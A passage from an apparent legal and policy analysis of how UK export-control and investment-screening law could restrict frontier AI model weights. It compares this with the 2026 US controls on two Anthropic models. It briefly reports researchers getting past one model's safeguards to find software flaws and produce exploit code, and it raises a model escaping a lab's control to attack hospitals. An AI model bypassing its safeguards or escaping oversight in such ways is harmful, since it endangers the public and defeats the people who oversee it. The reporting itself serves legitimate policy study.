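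Model weights that a thief has posted online might not count as generally available if that term covers only information people can obtain lawfully. Imperial College London takes a similar view of material that someone has published in breach of a statutory ban. An order forbidding a British company to share the stolen weights abroad would then not have to meet the section 8 test for public information.

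### How would a court review the minister's decision?

Two long disputes over arms exports give some idea. In the first, the pressure group Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged licences for military equipment that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen. Under the licensing criteria, ministers had to refuse a licence if there was a clear risk that the equipment might be used in serious violations of international humanitarian law. The government lost on one point because, as the Court of Appeal's *The Queen (on the application of Campaign Against the Arms Trade)* (2019) summarises, it had neither decided nor tried to decide whether the Saudi-led coalition had broken that law in the past.

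Etherton, Irwin and Singh (2019), in *Campaign Against Arms Trade, R (On the Application Of)*, explained that a court cannot interfere just because it would have preferred a different process, and called the threshold for irrationality "deliberately high". But a minister must take reasonable steps to find out what is relevant to the decision. The government had to reconsider, but the judges did not say whether Britain should sell the arms, and existing licences were not automatically suspended. Landmark Chambers' *Divisional Court hands down judgment* reports that the court dismissed a second challenge in 2023.

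The other dispute was about F-35 fighter aircraft. In September 2024 ministers suspended export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, but made an exception for F-35 parts that were not identifiably going to Israel. The Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq challenged the exception. In the High Court, Males and Steyn held that the claim faced "a high hurdle", because ministers who answer to Parliament considered the exception vital to the UK's security. They refused permission for the case to go ahead, and the Court of Appeal's *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025) records that Al-Haq was refused permission to appeal that November. In *An affirmation of orthodox principles*, the law firm HSF Kramer interprets the High Court's decision as confirming that ministers have significant discretion on national security and foreign policy.

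If judges took the same approach to an AI order, the London lab would do best to challenge how the minister reached the decision. It might show that nobody had asked the AI Security Institute whether the training method was dangerous, or that officials had never considered anything less than a ban. It would be much less likely to persuade a court that the minister had overestimated the danger.

Still, neither case closely matches the lab's. Both were about licensing decisions under an existing order, and the campaigners wanted ministers to restrict more exports. The lab would be challenging the order itself and defending its own freedom to communicate. It could also rely on section 8, which played no part in either case. Section 8 requires that an interference be "no more than is necessary", which gives judges a firmer standard than irrationality. It is also ordinary domestic law, whereas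 much of Al-Haq's case depended on treaties that British courts usually have no power to interpret.

The lab could also rely on the right to freedom of expression under the Human Rights Act 1998. Courts decide for themselves whether a restriction on that right is proportionate, but they would give weight to a minister's view of national security.

A challenge would have practical problems even if the law favoured the lab. In both arms cases the judges heard some of the evidence in secret, with security-cleared lawyers representing the claimant's interests, so the lab might never see the intelligence behind the order. The courts may also be too slow. Campaign Against Arms Trade began its claim in December 2015 and won its appeal in June 2019, and Al-Haq waited almost ten months for a ruling on the September 2024 decision. An emergency order could expire, or nearly expire, in that time. A court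 can hear an urgent case faster and can suspend an order in the meantime, but it would hesitate to suspend one when the lab could then publish the method immediately. The lab might win only after the order had expired and its competitors had found the method themselves.

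## Why can the Act not stop AI research inside the UK?

Suppose the London lab stops sending anything abroad, trains its next model in a British data centre, and uses thousands of copies of it there to develop a successor. Ministers could not use the *Export Control Act 2002* to stop this, even with an emergency order. The Act covers goods, technology and help that cross the border or may be used abroad, and a model can speed up AI research without anything leaving the data centre.

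### What each power requires

An emergency order is exempt only from the limits in section 5. Like every other order, it must stay within sections 1 to 4, which define what a control is and require a foreign element.

Export controls apply to goods leaving the UK. Transfer controls apply only when the recipient or destination is abroad, or when there is reason to expect use abroad. Technical assistance controls apply only to help provided outside the UK, so they would not cover an American consultant who spent three months in London helping the lab train its model.

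Trade controls, under section 4, are less straightforward. They cover the "acquisition", "disposal" and "movement" of goods, and the section does not expressly require any of this to happen abroad. Acquisition includes buying, hiring and borrowing, which raises the question of whether ministers could forbid the lab to buy AI chips.

Ministers probably could not use trade controls under section 4 of the *Export Control Act 2002* to stop a London lab from buying chips to use in London. They may impose trade controls only for the purpose of controls "corresponding to or connected with" those on exports or transfers. Ministers could argue that a connection exists because advanced chips already need an export licence, but blocking the lab's purchase would do little to keep chips in the country. The Act's explanatory notes also describe a much narrower plan for section 4, which was to control overseas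 deals in military equipment and in goods under an arms embargo.

Damage to the UK's national security is the first harm listed in the Act's Schedule, so ministers can stop a lab from sending model weights abroad because someone there might use them to attack British hospitals. But under the Act they cannot stop the lab from building the same model in London, even if the model might escape the lab's control and attack those hospitals itself.

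Section 2 also lets ministers control only the transfer of technology, and most research involves more than transfers. During a training run, the lab's servers repeatedly adjust the model's weights. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, write code, run experiments and use the results to choose the next ones. Data moves between machines during this work, but none of it falls under section 2 if all the machines are in Britain and nobody expects the technology to be used abroad.

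An order could cover agents that use services in other countries. If a lab's agent in London sends its code to a model on the parent company's servers in California for checking, technology has left the UK. Ministers could forbid that, but the lab could then use a model in London to check the code.

### A handover between two British teams

Section 2(2)(c) of the *Export Control Act 2002* comes closest to an exception, because it allows controls on transfers within the UK when there is reason to expect use abroad. Suppose a team in London trains a model's weights and hands them to a team in Edinburgh, which prepares models for release. The parent company then plans to run the finished model in California.

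Section 2 refers to a transfer from a person or place to another person or place, so two employees or two offices should be enough, even though both teams work for the same company. The lab might argue that a company cannot transfer something to itself. The test for use abroad is also easy to meet, because it is enough that the technology "may" be used there. In a multinational company, nearly any useful result may end up at the overseas headquarters.

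Ministers could therefore require a licence for the handover and refuse to grant it. That would make sense if they suspected that someone in Edinburgh was about to send the weights to California. Blocking the handover is safer than trying to stop the upload, which is quick and which officials may not notice.

The lab could respond by cutting off the parent's access and promising to use the model only in Britain. It could also argue that article 2 of the sketched order already makes it a crime to send the weights abroad without a licence, and that ministers should not assume its staff will break that law. Ministers might reply that the order will expire within 12 months and that the Act sets no deadline for the expected use. That reply is reasonable if the parent still plans to run the model after the order ends, but much weaker if the lab has really separated its work from the parent's.

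Ministers can use this route only for the purposes for which Parliament gave them the power. Blocking the transfer to Edinburgh because the technology would then go to California is well within those purposes. But forbidding London researchers to share results with colleagues in the same office, because anything useful might one day be used abroad, would in effect be a ban on research. If the lab obtained an email in which an official wrote that the aim was to pause its research, it would have a good chance of overturning the order.

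Section 6 removes only the list of permitted grounds for an emergency order. Ministers could argue that such an order may serve any purpose, but it would be surprising if an exception to one section of an export law gave them a general power over British laboratories.

Section 8 is another obstacle, because colleagues who share results are arguably communicating in the ordinary course of scientific research, and any interference with that must be no more than necessary. Ministers worried about use abroad can usually ban transfers abroad, which interferes less than restricting sharing within the UK. Export control is the wrong power for addressing concerns about the research itself.

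Even a valid ban on handovers would let the London team continue its research. Ministers might try to treat every copy between two racks of servers as a transfer between two "places". The Act's definition of a place includes a vehicle, vessel or aircraft, so a place can be fairly small, but a court would be unlikely to accept that two racks in one room are separate places. One team using one data centre could therefore train the successor without making a transfer that ministers could control.

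### How an order could still slow the lab down

An order on transfers could disrupt research in Britain without regulating it. How much would depend on how the lab works.

The most obvious problem would be computing power. If the lab rents servers in Norway, article 2 of the sketch would stop it from sending covered weights there for further training. The lab would have to find room in British data centres, which could take months if they were full. A lab that already did all its training in Britain would lose no computing power.

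Losing contact with colleagues abroad could matter too. If a training run fails in London, an engineer in California can help only if someone shows her what went wrong, and article 5 might forbid that. The parent's American staff could still send advice to London or explain a better training method, because they are not United Kingdom persons, but the London team would have to listen without saying much about its own work.

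The parent company's computer systems might cause the most trouble in the first few days. If the two offices share a code library, the lab would need a licence before it saved any covered file that staff in California could open. Without one, it would have to block the parent's access or move its work to separate systems. Until then, its lawyers might tell researchers to stop saving anything the order covered, which would halt much of their work.

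Ministers could use these problems to bargain with the lab. The lab would probably want a licence to keep using its servers in Norway, and ministers could attach conditions to it. A limit on who can open the weights clearly belongs in a transfer licence, but a requirement to stop training the model's successor in London does not, and the lab might challenge it on the same grounds as a stretched use of section 2(2)(c). The lab might still accept an informal pause if it needed the servers badly enough, but a lab with enough chips in Britain could refuse.

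### Could ministers find out what a lab holds?

Article 7 of the sketch would make the lab report on the weights it holds. Section 7 of the *Export Control Act 2002* does not limit such duties to exporters or licence applicants, so a lab that never sent anything abroad might still have to report. Imposing these duties is the most direct power the Act gives ministers over domestic work.

However, the duties must be part of a control order. Section 2(1) allows provisions "for or in connection with the imposition of transfer controls", so ministers could not make an order that only collected information about AI research. The explanatory notes to the *Export Control Act 2002* link the duties to Britain's international reporting obligations, for example to the United Nations register of conventional arms. The notes are not law, but they suggest that the drafters saw the duties as part of running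 export controls.

Officials could easily justify some questions. They cannot enforce a ban on moving weights without knowing where the weights are, and they need test results to decide which transfers to license. If the order covers models above a compute threshold, they also need to know which training runs are about to cross it. A question about how many AI agents are working on the successor is harder to connect with transfers, although ministers could say the answer shows how much damage a leak would do. A demand for weekly reports on every experiment would probably be too broad to justify.

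These duties would end when the order ends. Ministers could act on the information they received only if another law gave them the power to do so. The order should therefore let officials pass the information to colleagues who work under other Acts.

### Patent secrecy and the National Security and Investment Act

Under section 22 of the *Patents Act 1977*, the head of the patent office can issue secrecy directions, which restrict the publication or sharing of a patent application whose contents might harm national security. There are only about 100 such cases a year, according to slides published by CIPA (2022), the patent attorneys' professional body. The power does not stop the research, and a lab can avoid it by keeping its method a trade secret instead of filing an application.

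The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* gives ministers much more power, letting them examine deals that may threaten national security and, if necessary, block or undo them. These deals can involve companies or "qualifying assets", which include land, physical property, and "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. The Act lists trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software as examples, so it almost certainly covers model weights and unpublished training methods. Weights and methods count only if they are used in connection with activities in the UK or with supplying people there, but the London lab's would meet that condition.

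The UK government's statement on how ministers expect to use their powers under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* commits them to assessing deals whether or not any party is overseas. If a British lab licensed its weights to another British company for use only in Britain, ministers could intervene under that Act but not under the Export Control Act.

Ministers would begin by "calling in" the deal, which means opening a formal assessment. They can do this if they reasonably suspect that someone has gained control of an asset, or plans to, and that this may create a risk to national security. Gaining control means acquiring a right or interest that lets a person use the asset, use it more than before, or direct how others use it. Ministers can call in a completed deal within six months of learning about it, and normally no later than five years after it took place.

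A fairly ordinary research agreement can count as an asset deal. The UK government's guidance for universities and other research organisations, *National Security and Investment Act*, gives the example of a company that takes a non-exclusive licence to results from a joint project. An agreement to fund research in return for rights over the results also counts, even before there are any results. Companies do not have to notify the government of asset deals, so officials may not hear of one until the buyer has the technology.

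Ministers have already used the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to block a technology licence. The University of Manchester had agreed to let a Beijing company use its designs for vision sensors, called SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, to develop and sell products. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) records that an order against the deal took effect on 20 July 2022. The law firm HFW's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Final Order made preventing the acquisition* says this was the first deal blocked under that Act. Silicon UK's *UK Blocks China Licensing Sensor Tech From Manchester University* reports that ministers were concerned about the technology's dual-use applications.

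### What an order under the 2021 Act can require

Once ministers have called in a deal, they can make an interim order the same day to stop the parties from doing anything that would undermine the assessment, such as handing over the weights. The order must be necessary and proportionate, but it does not need a vote in Parliament. The assessment can last 30 working days, and ministers can add 45 more. After that, they need the buyer's agreement to extend it further. Time spent waiting for information they have formally demanded does not count towards these limits.

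To make a final order, ministers must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the deal creates a risk to national security. Under section 26 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, the order can require people "to do, or not to do, particular things", and can appoint someone to supervise them. It can also cover conduct abroad by British nationals, people who live or do business in the UK, and companies formed under UK law. This group is wider than the Export Control Act's definition of a United Kingdom person. It would include a French researcher living in London, and might include the American parent if the parent itself did business in the UK.

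Ministers rarely block deals under the National Security and Investment Act. In the year to 31 March 2026, the government received 1,324 notifications, called in 60 deals and made nine final orders, only one of which blocked a deal, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Five of the nine involved British buyers. For notified deals that ended in a final order, the median time from notification to order was 122 working days.

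The 2021 Act could apply within the lab's corporate group. The law firm Cripps warns in *Why that group restructuring might not be as straightforward as you think* that the Act still covers internal reorganisations, although the government plans to exempt some of them. If the parent gained a right to use each new model the lab trained, ministers could arguably call that in for review.

### Why the 2021 Act does not cover research either

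Ministers can act under the 2021 Act only when someone acquires something. The lab could argue that building a new model is not an acquisition, because nobody gains control of an existing asset. Ministers might reply that, read very literally, the lab "acquires a right" in the new weights as soon as it has made them. But their own statement on the call-in power suggests otherwise, because it treats the creation of a new company as relevant only if control over an existing company or asset also changes.

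The table compares the two Acts. Every "yes" in the last column also depends on a risk to national security.

| Event | Export Control Act 2002 | National Security and Investment Act 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The lab trains a successor in Britain on chips it already owns | No | No |
| The lab buys more chips for a British data centre | Probably not | Possibly |
| The lab licenses weights to a British company for use only in Britain | No | Yes |
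| The lab emails weights to a foreign company that buys the right to use them | Yes | Yes |
| An employee emails weights to a friend abroad who has no right to them | Yes | No |
| A new owner buys the lab | No, but later transfers abroad could count | Yes |

Buying chips is the most interesting case for domestic research. Chips are physical property that a lab gains the right to use by buying or leasing them. The government's statement makes a call-in more likely for assets that could be used in one of 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI. If ministers believed that a large new cluster would let the lab automate its research dangerously, they could try to call in the purchase and forbid the lab to use the chips for that purpose. This would be an unusual use of the Act, and ministers would have to show that the risk came from the purchase and not from the lab's existing research.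 The ban would not affect chips the lab already had.

Ministers would have the most influence if somebody bought the lab. A buyer of more than a quarter of an AI company often has to notify the government and wait for approval. The government said in its March 2026 response on the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* that it would narrow the AI category to companies that create or modify AI systems, which would still include the lab. Ministers could approve the purchase on condition that the weights stay in Britain, or that training stop until security improved, provided the condition addressed a risk that the purchase created.

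But if the lab's American parent bought it before 12 November 2020, ministers cannot call in that purchase.

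## What happened when the United States applied export controls to AI models?

The United States has twice tried to apply export controls to AI models. In January 2025 it put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its control list, but it never enforced the rule. In June 2026 it required a licence before any foreign person could use two named models, and their developer, Anthropic, switched them off for all users for 18 days. No other government appears to have used export controls on named frontier models, so the June 2026 case is the closest precedent for British ministers.

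### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, it was the first rule to place the weights of advanced models under export control. It created a new list entry, 4E091, for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is roughly four months of continuous work for 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations per second. The entry did not cover weights that anyone could download.

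The rule also sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, got preferential access. Countries under an American arms embargo faced near-total restriction, and all other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import.

Chip companies and allies in the middle group objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, which it thought "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and confirmed that nobody had ever enforced it. This removed the entry for model weights, according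 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The November rule also tightened controls on chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, equal to 2,000 chips that each just meet the British list's minimum of 6,000. Like the British lists, the American list now covers the chips that train models but has no entry for the weights.

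British drafters could still adopt the 10^26 figure in an order of their own, but they would have no practical experience to draw on, because no lab ever had to apply for a licence under it.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Rescinding the rule did not affect the laws behind it, and the Commerce Department had already used those laws in a very different way.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government found out about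 their report.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. In American export law, "foreign person" broadly means foreign companies and governments, and people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. The term included Anthropic's own foreign employees in San Francisco. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

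According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. American customers lost access too, although the letter did not restrict them.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak", meaning that it got past the safeguards only for a particular kind of task. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. In later tests, it found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, according to a Reuters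 report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic still wanted government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

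The second ground was a regulation that lets officials tell a company it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. This one was broader than earlier letters. Just Security explains that the department has fairly regularly sent similar letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, much as British officials can notify an individual exporter.

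Lawyers doubted the letter's legality for several reasons. A risk involving Chinese or Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a Canadian accountant. American regulations also define technology as information "required" for developing, producing or using another item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify such an item. The definition does include the word "models", but has done so since at least 1996. British lists have the same ambiguity.

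The biggest doubt concerned remote access. Anthropic's customers sent queries to its servers and never received the weights. American officials had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the software's code or other technology. The Remote Access Security Act, still before Congress, would give officials power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought officials did not already have it.

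Four members of Congress also questioned the procedure, asking in a letter to Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control agency, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

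No court has settled any of this. Legion, a legal technology company with software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped the case once access returned. The department could therefore send another letter and face the same dispute again.

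### How access came back

Lutnick relaxed the control in a second letter on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his decision to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. An annex named these partners, which were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's.

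Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with weaker safeguards came back first. Officials can vet a short list of organisations but not hundreds of millions of users, which helps explain why. On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, at the government's request but without a formal control.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. It blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. On 30 June Lutnick posted that the controls "are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export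 restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The government won substantial concessions from 18 days of control, including changes to a product and commitments about future ones. It is less clear whether the controls made anyone safer. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could have found the same flaws with a model that stayed online throughout.

### The effect in Britain

British users lost both models on the same night as everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses and governments in allied countries losing access without warning or contractual remedy, some in the middle of a task. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that by the Monday, Downing Street was lobbying the White House for an exemption. Two days later, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the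 answer was "zero chance".

Losing Mythos 5 probably mattered more for security, because its users were looking for flaws in their own systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted" by the loss. The exemptions of 26 June did not help British organisations. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for its foreign partners.

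A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the UK AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. A peer replied that the institute had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the model anyway, and asked for a statutory power to delay launches. The minister preferred to leave AI risks to existing sector regulators. The UK therefore had early access to the models but no say in their release or withdrawal.

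Even that early access now looks less secure. In September, ITPro reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. It is also unclear whether the Trump administration's new framework for frontier models prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner (2026) raises this question in *The Many Open Questions* and notes that the administration has not published the framework.

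One response has been interest in building a British model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that a group including the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. If they succeed, the UK will have valuable model weights whose export ministers may want to restrict.

### Which American steps could British ministers copy?

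The two governments' powers differ in most respects, although either can act very quickly.

| | American controls of June 2026 | UK emergency control order |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Unpublished letter to one company | Published order, laid before Parliament |
| Who loses access | Foreign persons anywhere, including in the US | People and places abroad, whatever their nationality |
| Items already abroad | American law can follow the item, whoever holds it | Covered only if a United Kingdom person makes or controls the transfer |
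| Speech and research | Constitutional right to free speech; exemptions for published information and fundamental research | Necessity test in section 8; Human Rights Act |
| Start | At once | At once, if ministers choose |
| End | When the commerce secretary decides | After 12 months at most, or after 40 days without Parliament's approval |

British ministers could copy the US letter in two stages. They would first make an order requiring anyone to get a licence before sending a frontier model's weights abroad if the Secretary of State has told them they need one. They could then write privately to a single lab. Existing end-use controls work this way, but their grounds are too narrow to cover most AI emergencies. Parliament would vote on the general rule without knowing who might receive a letter.

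Sending letters would be faster and more discreet than naming a model in an order, but it would also make it harder to hold ministers to account. Section 8 would apply when ministers made the order, but not directly to each letter. Parliament might reasonably ask for the order to list the grounds on which ministers could send a letter.

UK ministers could not copy the US rule that shut out foreign staff and customers inside the United States. For example, they could not use section 2 of the Export Control Act to stop a French engineer at the London lab from opening the weights at her desk, because her nationality alone is no reason to expect the weights to be used abroad.

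This limit would help a British lab comply. Anthropic could not tell which customers were American, but most companies can guess fairly well which country a customer is in. Some people would disguise their location, so the lab might still have to ask for proof of it. With 90 minutes' notice, the lab might well switch everything off, as Anthropic did.

Ministers would also face an argument about remote access like the American one, because it is unclear whether the Act lets them ban foreign customers from querying a model hosted in London.

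**Reach over items abroad.** If the Commerce Department sent the London lab's American parent a similar letter about a new model, the parent would have to cut off the lab's access because the lab is a foreign company. If the lab already had a copy, American law could also require a licence before the lab sent it on to Norway. A British order, however, would not bind the parent's American staff, who already have a copy.

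The November chip rule goes further still because, as Morrison Foerster explains, it covers later transfers even by people who had no part in the original sale. UK ministers could not include a similar rule in an order, because outside the UK the Act applies only to United Kingdom persons and what they control. They would have to ask the US government to act instead.

Ministers could easily copy the second letter by licensing transfers to named organisations, without going back to Parliament. They could also offer to lift a control if a lab improved its safeguards. Anthropic's promises went well beyond exports, and a British lab could make similar ones voluntarily. If it refused, ministers could impose only licence conditions connected with transfers.

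Section 6 does not allow an order without an end date, but the American controls lasted only 18 days. If British ministers had made an emergency order on 12 June and revoked it on 30 June, it would have ended well before the 40-day deadline for parliamentary approval, and neither House would have had to vote on it. The need for approval is a check on controls that last for months, but a short control that achieves its purpose in the first fortnight could largely avoid that check. Ministers would still have to publish the order and answer questions.

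### Are model weights speech?

Anyone the US government forbids from publishing model weights could argue that the ban violates their First Amendment right to free speech. A similar dispute arose in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a munition. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that knowledge of encryption spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and that the government had dismantled most of the export controls by 2000.

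Some researchers had meanwhile gone to court. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held by two to one that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

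This reasoning may not extend to weights. A programmer can learn how an encryption method works by reading its source code, but nobody learns much from reading billions of numbers, and people want weights mainly to use the model. But source code also does something when a computer runs it, and researchers who study the inside of a model do learn from its weights, so a developer who publishes them gives other scientists something to examine as well as a tool.

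Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system for them should have First Amendment protections regardless. American courts reviewing licences for speech have generally looked for clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but the department published no criteria for granting one. The events of June 2026 were still a poor test of the free speech argument, because Anthropic was selling access to its models and had no plan to publish the weights.

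A British court could avoid most of this debate. Section 8 protects making information generally available, whether or not the information expresses an idea, so a lab would not have to prove that its weights were speech. But the lab would have weaker protection than in the United States, where judges can strike down a statute that violates the First Amendment. British judges can quash a minister's order but not the Act itself.

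### China's draft controls

China is taking a more conventional approach. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). The draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American letter did almost the reverse, cutting off online users who never had the weights. The Chinese draft is close to article 6 of the sketched British order.

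The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. This matters well beyond China because Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of some of the most capable open models. Anyone who already has those weights could keep using them, but a company releasing a new restricted model might still need permission, which the Chinese government could delay or refuse. British ministers could also require a licence for a first release, but only if they could show it was necessary under section 8.

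Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). British ministers could adapt that idea with an emergency order that let a lab send weights abroad only after giving the ECJU, say, 14 days' notice. A ban would follow if officials found a serious danger. This would interfere less with research than an immediate ban, and it would remove the lab's chance to upload everything while ministers were deciding.

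## Would an order work, and would ministers use it?

An emergency order would probably stop a lab that intended to comply from sending its model weights abroad. It would do much less to stop someone determined to send them, because officials cannot see most electronic transfers and usually learn about them from the sender's own records.

### Who would enforce the order?

The ECJU audits companies that hold export licences. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) investigates suspected breaches, and Border Force helps it stop goods at ports and airports. If HMRC wants a prosecution, the Crown Prosecution Service, or its counterpart in Scotland or Northern Ireland, decides whether to bring one.

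According to HM Government's annual report for 2025, inspectors audit companies that use open licences, and companies with standard licences if they make electronic transfers. They aim to contact a company soon after it gets its first licence, return at intervals that depend on the risk, and go back within six to eight months if the company fails. In 2025, 33% of first checks found all the paperwork in order, while 24% found significant errors, such as sending items to a country the licence did not cover. A lab that had never dealt with export controls would probably make more mistakes than these companies, which had applied for licences and could expect an inspection.

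A lab without a licence would not be on the inspectors' list. The reporting duty in article 7 of the sketched order would fill that gap.

Audits are fairly common and convictions are very rare:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECJU compliance checks | 244 | 270 | 383 |
| ECJU warning letters | 42 | 41 | 66 |
| Licence suspensions after checks | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Voluntary disclosures to HMRC | 260 | 310 | 267 |
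| Seizures of goods | 266 | 233 | 172 |
| Settlements paid instead of prosecution | 9 (£2.3m) | 14 (£5.1m) | 4 (£4.3m) |
| Convictions | 0 | 1 | 0 |

HMRC had ten criminal investigations open in 2025, four of which were awaiting trial. The courts have convicted only two exporters since 2021. One paid an £80,000 penalty for sending military training equipment to Qatar, and the other a £660 fine for sending four kilograms of a chemical to Pakistan.

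The government publishes no separate figures for intangible transfers. Border Force can seize only physical goods, and both convictions and all four of the 2025 settlements were about exports of goods. The audits must have covered some electronic transfers, since inspectors visit companies that make them, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

### The Airbus settlement

The best evidence on electronic transfers came in July 2026. According to HMRC's *Notice to exporters 2026/17* (2026), Airbus Operations Limited paid £6,409,388, mostly for failing to keep accurate records of controlled technology it transferred under its open licences. HMRC's *Airbus Operations Limited has paid a record £6.4 million* calls this its largest settlement for strategic export offences.

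Nothing published suggests that Airbus sent anything it could not have had a licence for. Squire Patton Boggs' *Airbus Operations Limited* notes that the official documents identify no unlicensed export. It explains that the records are hard to keep because giving a colleague abroad access to a shared folder, unlike shipping a crate, may create no paperwork, and few company systems automatically record everything the law requires. The law firm recommends logging who opens files, and from where, instead of trying to record each file as somebody sends it.

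The case shows that HMRC takes electronic transfers seriously, but HMRC learned of the breaches because Airbus reported itself. The breaches took place before November 2022, so more than three and a half years passed before the settlement. An emergency order on AI would have expired long before a similar case ended.

HMRC has also pursued a British company over dealings entirely abroad. HMRC's *Agreed compound settlements for strategic export and sanction offences* (2026) records that Illumina Cambridge paid £7.4 million for its involvement in supplying sanctioned goods from one overseas company in its group to another, partly for export to Russia. Illumina, which reported itself, had breached sanctions rules, but article 3 of the sketched order would cover a similar case, in which the London lab arranges for a foreign affiliate to pass on the weights.

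HMRC does not normally offer a settlement to an exporter that meant to break the rules. A lab that knowingly sent its weights abroad would therefore risk a trial, with up to ten years in prison for those responsible. That risk should worry managers much more than a £6 million payment, which a large AI company could easily afford.

### How long does it take to send a model?

Each number in a model's weights is called a parameter. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte if the lab stores each parameter in one byte. There are eight bits in a byte, and a fast data centre connection carries 10 billion bits per second:

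1,000,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

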